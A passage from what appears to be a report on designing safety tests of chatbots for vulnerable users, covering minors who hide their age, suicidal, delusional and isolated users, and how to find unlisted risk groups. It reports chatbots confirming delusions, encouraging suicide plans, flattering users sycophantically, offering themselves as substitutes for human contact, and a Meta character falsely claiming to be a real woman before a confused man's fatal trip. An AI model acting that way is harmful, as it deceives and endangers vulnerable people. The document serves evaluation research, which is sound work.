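Testing with real children in distress would remove some of these problems, but an evaluator cannot ethically expose a suicidal 14-year-old to a chatbot to find out whether it responds badly. If the reply made her worse, the test would have caused the harm. If she disclosed a plan, the researchers would have to step in, and the conversation would no longer show what happens when nobody is watching. Requiring a parent's consent would also exclude some of the children at greatest risk, such as a girl who, like the invented Amara, lives with an abusive father.

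Teenagers who are well can still help, with their own and their parents' consent. They can rewrite the adults' messages in their own words, point out anything that sounds false, and hold ordinary conversations about school or friends. They cannot supply the language a teenager in crisis would use, but developers have real conversations that could, and the institute has asked OpenAI to share data with outside evaluators. Studying past conversations would not expose children to new risk from the chatbot, although it would require strong privacy protection.

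### Minors who do not reveal their age

A user's age may be stated in the account or the chat, suggested by hints such as a mention of a locker combination or a driving test, or not indicated at all. An evaluator who tests only accounts registered to teenagers will miss minors who registered as adults or did not log in.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, has measured how much knowing a user's age can matter. Mock and Parham (2026), in *Child AI Safety*, describe its work on self-harm, chatbots that act as doctors or therapists, and emotional dependence. They had already noticed that some failures began with ordinary questions about drugs or symptoms, and that a chatbot might refuse a teenager's direct request to be their therapist but gradually take on the role while offering coaching or grief support.

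The company's results followed in September. According to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, Vals AI held 648 simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health with nine assistants, 72 with each. The company tested the developer versions, which have no teen accounts. When the researchers told the assistants that the user was a teenager, the rate of critical errors fell from 31.1% to 11.5%.

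TecnoAndroid reports an overall error rate of 27.5% and says the errors occurred in the first reply, but the researchers it quotes say most errors came late, so the figure probably covers whole conversations. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of the nine assistants, at 9.7%, compared with nearly 14% for ChatGPT, 17% for Claude and 32% for Gemini. Each assistant was tested in 72 conversations, so the gap between Muse Spark and ChatGPT is only about three conversations. Stating the user's age had a much larger effect, though the comparison is fair only if the same conversations were run with and without the age.

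Telling a chatbot that a user is under 18 does not necessarily turn on the account's teen safeguards. The institute's testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote about puberty, middle-school homework and summer camp. After about 1,000 prompts over seven days, OpenAI's age-prediction system had not moved any of the accounts to the teen version, even when a tester said she was 13, which ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies.

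Adults playing children may be especially unsuited to this test because OpenAI's system considers patterns of use and how old the account is, as well as the subject of conversation. It might recognise a real 13-year-old more easily, or reclassify an account after several more weeks. Stating an age in the chat did not trigger the safeguards within a week, but the test did not measure how many real teenagers the system misses.

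Minors who give no hint of their age need their own share of the testing budget, because the chatbot probably fails them more often and the developer would have to fix those failures differently, with better age detection or safer replies for everyone. The test profiles should include some teenagers who hint at their age and some who don't, because the adults writing the profiles will be tempted to add hints such as a mention of school. The judge model still has to know each user's real age, or it will score the replies as if an adult had received them.

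Suppose an evaluator can run 1,000 test conversations for minors and guesses that 30% of minors hide their age. If the Vals AI failure rates applied and failures were equally severe in both groups, Neyman allocation would give 383 conversations to minors who hide their age and 617 to the others. The combined failure rate would be 17.4%. If the evaluator tested only minors whose age the chatbot knew, the reported rate would be 11.5%.

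The 30% figure is invented, and nobody outside the developers has good data to replace it. The combined rate would be 13.5% if 10% of minors hid their age and 23.3% if 60% did. An evaluator should therefore report the two failure rates separately and give the combined rate only as a range.

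## Choosing test users in crisis, with delusional beliefs, or isolated

Unlike age, a user's despair or delusion can deepen from one message to the next, so evaluators have to choose how severe the condition is when a test conversation starts and how long to let the conversation continue. Isolation is harder to test because it may take months to do harm.

### From suicidal thoughts to a plan

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* presents a test called MIRROR-Eval, which covers the point where suicidal thoughts turn into a plan. The researchers, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, based six test users on a psychological autopsy study, which reconstructs the lives of people who died by suicide. The six are a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68.

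Each test user has an ideation version, who thinks about dying but has no specific plan, and a planning version, who has a method or a time in mind. The researchers chose these two stages because, according to clinical theories, moving from ideation to planning calls for a different response.

The test covered eight chatbot configurations: three characters on Character.AI (a therapist, a bully and a best friend), the companion app Replika, and four general assistants. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of person, stage and configuration, 960 in total. They used the public versions, so the results include whatever safeguards ordinary users get. A Google model, Gemma 3, played the users. GPT-5.4 judged the conversations, checking for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan, shaming the user or discouraging professional help. The researchers call each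 instance a red flag.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags, ideation | Average red flags, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
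| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | under 2 | under 2 |

Replika and Gemini looked almost equally safe with users who thought about suicide but had no plan. With users who had a plan, Replika produced more than four times as many red flags as Gemini. An evaluator who tested only users without a plan would have missed most of this difference.

The stage also changes which users seem most at risk. Averaged over all eight configurations, the 19-year-old man received the fewest red flags at ideation (6.2 per conversation) and the second most at planning (15.5), after the widow. The 26-year-old woman received the most at ideation (9.9) and the fewest at planning (6.6). An evaluator therefore could not save money by testing half of the people at one stage and assuming the other stage would look similar.

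These failure rates depend heavily on the cut-off. If a single red flag counted as a failure, Claude Sonnet 5 would fail in 46.7% of its conversations and GPT-5.5 in 48.3%, three to five times the rates in the table. Checking whether a chatbot recognises the user's risk is a poor substitute for counting red flags at either cut-off. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more red flags.

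The judge may account for some of the gap between stages, because explicit talk of a plan is easier to flag. The judge and GPT-5.5 have the same developer. Six experts reviewed the wording of the scoring standard, and most approved nearly all of it, but they did not check the judge's scores against their own. The simulated users' language and family circumstances are Singaporean, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

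### What an equal split costs

Every combination gets ten conversations, which makes products easy to compare because each is tested with the same people at the same stages. Ten conversations are too few to learn much about how one chatbot responds to one person, but each configuration has 120 in total, 60 per stage.

An evaluator estimating total harm from one chatbot would assign more of those 120 conversations to the planning stage. Suppose that users at the ideation stage are three times as common as users with a plan, and that a failure with someone who has a plan counts ten times as much (both figures are invented). For failure rates, the evaluator can use the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more red flags, which was 23.3% at ideation and 10.0% at planning. The severity-weighted rule then gives 84 conversations to planning and 36 to ideation, so each of the six people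 has 14 planning conversations and six ideation conversations.

An equal split makes the standard error of the harm estimate only 8% larger than this split does, compared with 20% in the earlier example with four groups.

The same rule assigns every further Grok conversation to ideation, because all 60 of its planning conversations had five or more red flags and so their results did not vary. This is reasonable if the only aim is to estimate harm, since another failure at planning would add almost nothing to the estimate. A developer trying to fix Grok would still want to read the planning conversations and vary them to find out what triggers the failures.

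The stages that got no conversations matter more than the split between the two that did. MIRROR-Eval itself describes five stages of a suicidal crisis, including one of early warning signs before any suicidal thoughts. If people with early signs greatly outnumber people with a plan, they could account for a large part of the total harm, even though each chatbot failure with them is less serious.

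### Whether simulated users follow their profiles

Dividing conversations by risk level helps only if the simulated user's behavior matches its profile. VERA-MH, a suicide-safety test from the mental-health company Spring Health, is one of the few tests that have been checked for this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Clinicians wrote ten adult profiles that varied in suicide risk, from none to immediate, and in how openly the person would talk about it. Three language models each played all ten profiles with three chatbots, producing 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five questions, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked directly about it and guided the person to human help.

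The VERA-MH clinicians agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A GPT-4o judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. Clinicians who checked SIM-VAIL's judge agreed much less closely. The two studies used different statistics, and the VERA-MH raters also had training, a detailed 30-item form and the same employer, all of which tend to make ratings more alike. Even so, when the VERA-MH raters disagreed, the most common split was between the best and worst ratings.

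The four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' "potentially very harmful" ratings. An evaluator who relied only on a judge model could therefore undercount serious failures, unless false alarms made up the difference.

The simulated users followed their profiles less well. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, and those that didn't match were nearly always lower. Their ratings of openness matched only 37% of the time, and with three levels, random matching would achieve about a third. Some of the mismatch may reflect different ideas about what counts as open, but an evaluator cannot assume that a model told to play a user who hides suicidal thoughts will hide them.

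People who hint at suicide are among the hardest for a chatbot to help. If an evaluator sets aside 200 conversations for high-risk people who say little, but the simulated users speak freely in many of them, the chatbot gets an easier test than planned. A clinician can read a few conversations per profile before the main test, and the evaluator can rewrite any profile that the simulated user strays from. Trying several models as the simulated user also helps. Clinicians found Gemini 3's writing more realistic than Claude Opus 4.1's, and said that repetition was the least realistic habit overall.

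VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, and only in adults. MIRROR-Eval includes two teenagers but also covers only suicide risk. *Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, covers mental-health crises more generally, but according to the comparison of tests in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, it has no multi-turn conversations and does not separate the stages of a crisis. Evaluators who want to test how a chatbot responds to domestic violence or a bad drug reaction over a long conversation will probably have to write new profiles.

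### Delusions with the same level of distress

Tests with distressed users might also cover people with delusions, who are often distressed too. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Delusion* by pairing every delusional test user with a control who had the same distress but no delusion.

Researchers collected 40 published accounts of people whose delusions began or grew stronger during long use of chatbots, from news reports, court filings and medical case reports. Claude Opus 4.6 recombined features of these cases to create 30 fictional people, and a researcher trained in clinical psychology reviewed the profiles. Ten of the 30 believe they have an intimate bond with the chatbot, eleven believe it is conscious or god-like, and nine believe they have a divine mission. One is a 22-year-old barista who has stopped eating proper meals after a breakup. In her delusional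 version, she says the chatbot fills her up emotionally and she no longer needs food.

A separate language model played each person for 16 turns. The person's distress rose in steps, and in the last four turns they hinted at self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. The delusional version and its control opened with the same calm messages and followed the same instructions about distress. The researchers used an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to play these people because the closed models they tried often stopped acting when a chatbot gave a harmful reply and commented on the reply instead. When this happens, evaluators lose the conversations in which the chatbot was failing.

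The study tested six chatbots in 4,200 conversations, many of which tested possible fixes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. The rate was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. All six had rates below 6% with the control users, but that comparison is not very informative, because a person without a delusion gives the chatbot nothing to confirm.

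Safety interventions are a fairer comparison, since both versions of the person needed one. Aquilina and colleagues counted a reply as an intervention if it pointed the user towards professional or other human help. In the dangerous last four turns, the small open model OLMo-3-7B intervened at least once in 66% of control conversations but only 22% of delusional ones. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 37% to 11%. Counted by turn, OLMo's rate fell by a factor of 4.5, from 37.2% to 8.3%, the largest drop in the study.

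An evaluator who tested only distressed users, as in the control, would have reported that OLMo offered help in two-thirds of the most dangerous conversations, and would have seen no sign of a problem with delusional users. When the researchers had the models rate the user's distress before replying, the models rated it "moderate" in at least 88% of the final turns in both versions. The vulnerable models rated the distress correctly but still offered help much less often when the user explained it through a delusion.

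Not every chatbot did worse with delusional users. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often with these users than with their controls. But Llama-3.3-70B still confirmed delusions in two-fifths of its turns, so a test that counted only referrals to a doctor or a friend would have overstated its safety.

Scoring replies for warmth would reward many harmful ones. When the open models acknowledged the feelings of a delusional user, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in the control conversations. Psychiatrists try to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that the threat is real. A judge model therefore needs to score sympathy with the person separately from agreement with the belief.

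Testing only distressed users could also mislead a developer about whether a fix works for delusional ones. Aquilina and colleagues told four open models to assess the user's distress before each reply. This cut the odds of a worse score for enabling harm by 64% in the control conversations, but by only about 3% in the delusional ones. Telling the models to look for delusions, and adding guidance on how to respond, reduced how much they confirmed delusions, but some models were bad at spotting them. OLMo missed 80% of the turns that contained one.

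The control is imperfect because the simulated user reacts to each reply, so the two conversations come to differ for reasons other than the delusion. Two raters with clinical psychology training also agreed only moderately with the intended labels when they judged whether a message contained a delusion. If some messages meant to be delusional read like ordinary distress, the real effect of a delusion is probably larger than the measured one.

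### Delusions outside the usual themes

The 30 people in *Lost in Delusion* have only three kinds of belief among them, although the cases they were based on were more varied. One man in the original reports feared persecution, and ChatGPT repeatedly told him he was right. He later killed his mother and himself. Another man feared persecution involving AI. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test persecutory delusions, delusions about the body, or drug-induced delusions.

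This gap matters because the results varied with the kind of belief. Chatbots reinforced harm most when the user believed in a divine mission, a belief held by only nine of the 30 people. Nobody knows whether a user with a persecutory belief, such as a man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him, would fare better or worse. Evaluators should test persecutory users as a separate set and compare them with the three existing themes before deciding whether to merge them.

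Profiles should also vary in how openly the person states the belief. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the earlier test from which Aquilina and colleagues took their safety scores, every model failed one scenario. The user asked for help with a commune or retreat that was really the beginnings of a cult, without ever stating a delusion, and the chatbot gave clear instructions. A sample of users who all declare themselves prophets would miss this kind of failure.

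### A simulated user with a long history

Sixteen turns is short compared with the conversations in published cases. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested longer histories by writing one conversation and giving it to every model.

In September 2025, a researcher talked to GPT-5.0 Instant for 116 turns while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The research team planned Lee's character and the themes in advance, using case reports and advice from psychiatrists, but the researcher playing him improvised in response to the chatbot. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed that it was becoming conscious, and Lee believed that he could edit reality.

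The researchers then gave the transcript to five models as if each had written Anima's part. The models saw either no history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, followed by one new message from Lee, such as a plan to stop his medication, hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cut off his family. Raters with psychology training scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written them.

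GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. A test that sent Lee's messages without the history would have understated this old model's risk late in the conversation by nearly two thirds. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores overall, at 0.26 and 0.12, and their replies contained more safety measures as the history grew. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, so a short test would have been enough to identify it as dangerous.

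With one fixed history, every model faces the same conversation, and the evaluator has to generate the 116 turns only once. But Claude Opus 4.5 had to continue a conversation it might never have reached on its own, so the result shows how a model behaves after another chatbot has gone wrong, not how often it goes wrong itself. Users do sometimes meet this situation, for example when a developer replaces the model behind a long-running chat, but the failure rate measures something different from the one in *Lost in Delusion*, where each chatbot built its own conversation.

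The study also has only one user, Lee. Nicholls and colleagues collected 200 replies to him, with a single reply for all but two combinations of model, history and message. The results therefore support a comparison of how these five models respond to a man like Lee, but provide little evidence about how they would respond to a woman who thinks the chatbot is her husband.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models, for using a script that adapted to the chatbot, and for leaving out delusions about AI itself. The first point is fair. The script adapted while the researcher was writing the history, but every model then received an identical copy. Lee's main delusion was about the simulation, but he also came to depend on Anima, and some test messages were about the chatbot's consciousness and a romance with it.

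Testing with real conversations avoids the problem of invented users. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses conversations from people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm to measure how a chatbot's behaviour changes with the number of earlier messages it can see. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases with 350 more messages of history, compared with 30.0% without those messages.

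The test used 589 histories from only 18 people, who cannot represent everyone with delusions. Long histories were also scarce. At the two longest settings for GPT-5.4, the researchers had no complete examples for two of the 16 behaviours they tracked. An evaluator can still use such conversations to check whether simulated users sound realistic and how much conversation length matters.

### Isolated users

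None of these methods suits isolation well. The best-known evidence comes from a four-week randomised trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025 with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. But they chose how much to use it, so the trial does not show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more.

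Evaluators can choose lonely users for testing without knowing whether chatbots contributed to their loneliness. If lonely people use chatbots more, they have more conversations that can go wrong. The uncertainty matters more for the severity weight, which depends on whether the chatbot's replies add to the isolation.

According to Nicholls and colleagues, research on real chat logs found that when users expressed attachment, chatbots often claimed to feel it too, and much longer use followed. This doesn't establish that the replies caused the longer use, since people who were already attached might have stayed anyway.

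MIRROR-Eval measures the chatbot's part more directly. One of its nine red flags marks replies that present the chatbot as better than human relationships or as a replacement for them. With users at the ideation stage, it was the most common red flag for all four general assistants, including the two safest. GPT-5.5's replies received 2.5 of these flags per conversation, out of about three flags in total. At both stages, replies to the widow received more of them than replies to any other test user. Developers seem to have made more progress in stopping their assistants from encouraging suicide than in stopping them from taking the place of other people.

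MIRROR-Eval cannot show whether isolated users get worse replies, because all six of its test users are isolated and withdrawn. To add a matched control, the evaluator could write two versions of the widow, one whose daughter visits every Sunday and one who sees nobody, and keep every other fact the same. Even if the chatbot offered itself as a substitute for company equally often to both, the failure would matter more for the widow who sees nobody.

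### Why slow harm escapes a normal test

The harm from isolation may not appear in any single reply. In one MIRROR-Eval conversation, Grok told the widow she could come back and talk at any hour, even three in the morning. A night nurse might say the same. The danger is that the widow does this every night for months and stops ringing the friend she used to talk to. A judge who reads one conversation cannot see whether that happens.

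Longer tests require more conversations because each sampled unit is now a person's whole period of use. Simulating one conversation a day for 60 days with each of 300 isolated users takes 18,000 conversations, more than the entire budget of 10,000 in the earlier example. Under the rule that adjusts for cost, a user whose test takes 60 conversations instead of one gets about an eighth as many tests.

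A simulated user also cannot become lonely. Its circumstances change only as instructed, so a language model told to see fewer friends will report seeing fewer friends whatever the chatbot does. Simulated users can show how often a chatbot encourages people to rely on it, but not whether people become more isolated. Only studies that follow real people over time can measure that, and they take too long to repeat for every new version of a chatbot.

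A practical compromise is to use the method Nicholls and colleagues used for delusions. The evaluator writes a few months of history for each isolated user once, including the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations if the product has one, and then tests how the chatbot replies to new messages at several points in that history. Thirty histories with ten test messages each would give 300 replies at a small fraction of the cost of 18,000 conversations. The judge would score each set of ten replies together, looking for patterns such as the chatbot mentioning the user's friends less often as the months go by.

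Counting what the chatbot fails to do also helps. Over 20 turns at the ideation stage, the general assistants in MIRROR-Eval encouraged contact with other people 3.6 times on average, and the companion apps 0.7 times. One reply without such encouragement is normal, but an assistant that never asks a lonely man about his brother in 60 conversations has probably missed something.

### How the studies divided their conversations

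| Study | Test users | How it divided the test | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* | 6 invented people | Ten conversations for each person, stage and chatbot | Early warning signs, crises other than suicide, the effect of isolation |
| Bentley and colleagues | 10 invented people | One conversation for each person, chatbot and simulating model | Minors, crises other than suicide |
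| Aquilina and colleagues | 30 invented people | Each delusional conversation matched with a control | Persecutory delusions, use over weeks |
| Nicholls and colleagues | 1 invented person | One reply for each model, message and length of history | Other people, how often a chatbot reaches such a conversation by itself |
| *DelusionEval* | 18 real people | 589 histories, with different amounts of earlier text | Users whom chatbots had not harmed |

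The four simulated studies spread their tests almost evenly. The main exception is Nicholls and colleagues, who sent four of their 16 messages only with the full history, so 80 of their 200 replies came from the most dangerous setting.

The evaluations differ most in how many people their conversations come from, and this limits what an evaluator can conclude more than the total number of conversations does. MIRROR-Eval has 60 conversations for each chatbot at each stage, but they come from only six people. If conversations with the same person are as similar as they were in SIM-VAIL, those 60 give about as much information as 13 independent ones. With the same total of 960 conversations, MIRROR-Eval could have covered 60 people, each talking to every chatbot once at each stage.

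Writing 60 profiles takes more expert time than writing six. Aquilina and colleagues reduced that time by having a model draft profiles from real cases and a trained reviewer check them, although a model may draft profiles that are too similar. Developers still need to test some profiles more than once to learn whether a failure happens every time or once in ten. An evaluator could run most profiles once, repeat only those in which the chatbot failed, and leave the repeats out of the group's failure rate.

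## Finding risky groups that nobody listed

In the earlier example, an evaluator divided 10,000 test conversations among three vulnerable groups and everyone else. Suppose the evaluator's list of groups left out people with early dementia, who make up 0.5% of users, and that the chatbot fails them in 10% of conversations, with a severity weight of 50 for each failure. All three figures are invented. These failures would add 250 units of harm per 10,000 conversations to the 294 units from all other users.

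A test with simulated users would miss all 250 units, because nobody wrote a profile of someone with dementia. Random sampling of real conversations would do little better. About 21 of the 4,264 conversations with "everyone else" would involve people with dementia, and about two of those would go wrong. The evaluator would count these two among about 23 ordinary failures and give each a weight of 1, so they would add only about five units to the total.

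Reweighting cannot correct this, and evaluators tend to repeat the mistake. An evaluator who drafts the next list from these results will see no failures with dementia patients and no reason to add them. The correction usually has to come from outside the test, often after somebody has been hurt.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks had not stopped the release.

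OpenAI had run automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, but they also covered answers about suicide and health. A few users had compared the update with the old version in a live test, and they seemed to like it. No test before the launch tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

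OpenAI had left out a kind of behaviour rather than a named group, but vulnerable people, such as those in a manic episode, would have faced most of the danger. The live comparison was unlikely to show this because few of its users would have been manic, and those who were might have rated the agreement highly. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, since people sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

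Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged another gap, which was that the company's first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm. In its example, someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have missed the danger or taken the message as play, and encouraged him with curious questions. A test list with only suicidal users would not have included anyone like him, because he feels wonderful.

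On October 27, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The company had already given these areas some attention. Its August post reported that GPT-5 gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. But OpenAI only made the two areas part of its standard tests six months after it withdrew the update.

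Nobody knows how much harm the update did. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 86 of the 185 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of these dates fell between April and September 2025. The update could explain that timing, but so could the memory across conversations that ChatGPT gained in April, or the growing number of chatbot users.

### Harmed users without a psychiatric history

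A list of diagnoses leaves out undiagnosed people. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how many harmed users have a diagnosis. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

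| History of the 28 patients | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 | 89% |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 | 86% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 57% |
| In their first psychotic episode | 17 | 61% |
| Chatbot brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 | 11% |

Most of the 61% who were in their first psychotic episode had some psychiatric history. Only four of the 28 people had no record of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of those 17 had been treated for something before. A test list that included "people who have had mental health treatment" would have covered most of the 28, but also many users at no special risk. The study probably understates how many harmed people had no psychiatric history, because it included only people who had received mental health care.

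The 185 reports give a higher share, but they are harder to interpret. Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and 43 (45%) did not. Only eight of the 90 reports by relatives, partners and others mentioned one. Their form had no question about diagnosis, so the other 82 reports don't show that the person had none. Counting those 82 as people without a diagnosis would bring the share to 68% across all the reports.

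Published case reviews don't settle the question either. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes its material as 35 reported instances of harm, but the 35 are publications, some of them conceptual articles with no patients, so they can't be used to calculate the share of people without a psychiatric history. *Characterizing the spiral*, another review, warns that psychiatric histories in this literature often come from self-reports or the media. It is frequently unclear whether someone became psychotic for the first time or had an undiagnosed condition that got worse, and no reported case has shown that a chatbot was the cause.

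The individual cases are more useful for drafting a list. In one, a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history replaced salt with sodium bromide after a chatbot gave him wrong medical information. He developed bromide poisoning, which caused paranoia and hallucinations. A list of mental health conditions would not have included him. He was at risk because he acted on a health answer without checking it, and an evaluator can write that behavior into a test profile.

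Other cases suggest testing for risks to autistic people, a group that many lists leave out. Abesadze and colleagues summarise a report on three autistic people aged 14, 17 and 30 who used chatbots intensively. One needed three hospital stays for mania, one became severely depressed, and one died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot. Among the people who reported their own harm in the 185 reports, 22% had a neurodevelopmental diagnosis, a category that includes autism. We can't tell whether 22% is unusually high without knowing how many chatbot users have such a diagnosis. It is still enough to justify some test conversations, because neither SIM-VAIL's five vulnerabilities nor the three areas in OpenAI's October post include autism.

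### A confused man and a chatbot that claimed to be real

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had never regained his mental focus after a stroke. The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

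On Facebook Messenger, he began writing to "Big sis Billie", Meta's chatbot character. The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, and gave him an address in New York. On March 25, 2025, he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

A test could have caught this failure with little effort. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long. He told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he kept asking whether it was real. A simulated user who gave the same details and asked the same question would probably have drawn the same replies. Four months after his death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's characters were still claiming to be real people and suggesting meetings.

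Horwitz does not report which users Meta considered in its testing, but Meta's internal rules for its chatbots give some idea of whom the company had in mind. The document, more than 200 pages long, did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages that allowed romantic conversations with children. It did not change the rules on romance with adults, which made no exception for vulnerable users such as a confused 76-year-old man.

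Incident data can also reach evaluators slowly. The AI Incident Database (2025) added this case on August 20, six days after the Reuters report and almost five months after the fall. An evaluator who waited for the database would have had no reason to add cognitive impairment to the list before then.

### Spending the exploration reserve

The exploration reserve for unlisted users (1,000 conversations in the earlier example) can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. To avoid repeating the list's assumptions, the evaluator can build user profiles from ordinary traits drawn at random, such as age, job, health, living situation and first language. One profile might describe a 58-year-old night driver who has just stopped taking his blood pressure tablets and wants advice on staying awake.

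As with listed groups, it is better to test many profiles once before repeating any. Suppose 5% of random profiles are high-risk, meaning the chatbot fails them in one conversation out of five, and it fails the rest in one out of 200. An evaluator with 1,000 conversations to run can try 700 profiles once each. About 35 of them will be high-risk, and the chatbot will fail about seven of those, along with about three ordinary profiles. The evaluator can then use the remaining 300 conversations to test these ten profiles 30 times each. The chatbot should fail each high-risk profile about six more times, and will probably not fail each ordinary one again. Using all 1,000 conversations to test 100 profiles ten times each would find only four or five high-risk profiles.

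To find out which trait caused a confirmed failure, the evaluator can change one fact at a time, for example by giving the driver his tablets back, and see whether the chatbot still fails.

People, like programs, can explore without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's experts spend considerable time talking to a new model this way before launch. In April 2025, some of them said that an updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the tests and user reactions were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The unscripted testing had found a sign of the problem, but no rule required the company to act on it. An evaluator should therefore decide before the test what a finding from the reserve will trigger, such as 100 further conversations or a new group on the list.

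After the episode, OpenAI said that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give feedback, having promised in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to let more users test models before release. Volunteers will find some problems that experts miss, but they are unlikely to include many confused elderly men or people in a manic episode.

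### Grouping conversations and reading reports

A developer with access to real conversations can look for unlisted groups without deciding on categories first. One program turns a summary of each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things get similar numbers. A second program, called a clustering algorithm, groups conversations with similar numbers into clusters. A person reads some conversations from each cluster and names it, and a judge model measures how often the chatbot failed in each cluster.

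The long role-plays that complicated Anthropic's count of vulnerable Claude users formed one such cluster, which would not appear on a list of diagnoses. But the study did its clustering after an initial screening, which could already have removed vulnerable people whose messages looked like technical requests.

Clustering can also group conversations by how they develop instead of by subject. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped their 810 simulated conversations by how the scores for concerning behaviour changed from turn to turn. They found four patterns: hardly any increase, a gradual increase, an early increase that lasted, and an increase that later reversed. The mix of patterns differed between vulnerabilities, intents and chatbots. A developer could apply the same method to real conversations, then read those with an early increase to see what kinds of people were in them.

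Small groups are easily lost in larger clusters. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, a group that accounts for 0.05% of them has only 50. If the chatbot fails in 10% of those and 0.5% of all conversations, the group has five of the 500 failures, or 1%. Clustering only the failures therefore makes the group's share 20 times larger. This works only for failures that the judge can recognise without knowing the user, and in a test by Kempermann and colleagues, much unsafe advice looked safe when the user was unknown.

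Complaints and reports of harm can reveal groups whose members never describe themselves to a chatbot. The Human Line Project, the support group that collected the 185 reports, began when its founder, Etienne Brisson, looked on Reddit for people with similar experiences and asked them to fill in an online form (WAER, 2026). He wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten replies, six of which described a death or a stay in hospital. He had sought serious cases, so these replies do not show how common such harm is, but they were enough to show that it deserved study.

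Researchers at King's College London then had clinicians read and code the reports. Of the 102 reports that clearly involved delusions, 16 had the theme of a scientific discovery. The test by Aquilina and colleagues covers three delusional themes but not this one, so an evaluator could add a user such as a retired engineer who thinks he has overturned relativity.

The design of a form limits what reports can reveal. The form for relatives had a checklist of harms, from arrest to divorce, and an open question about how the person had changed. Relatives could report a harm missing from the list only under "other" or in answer to the open question.

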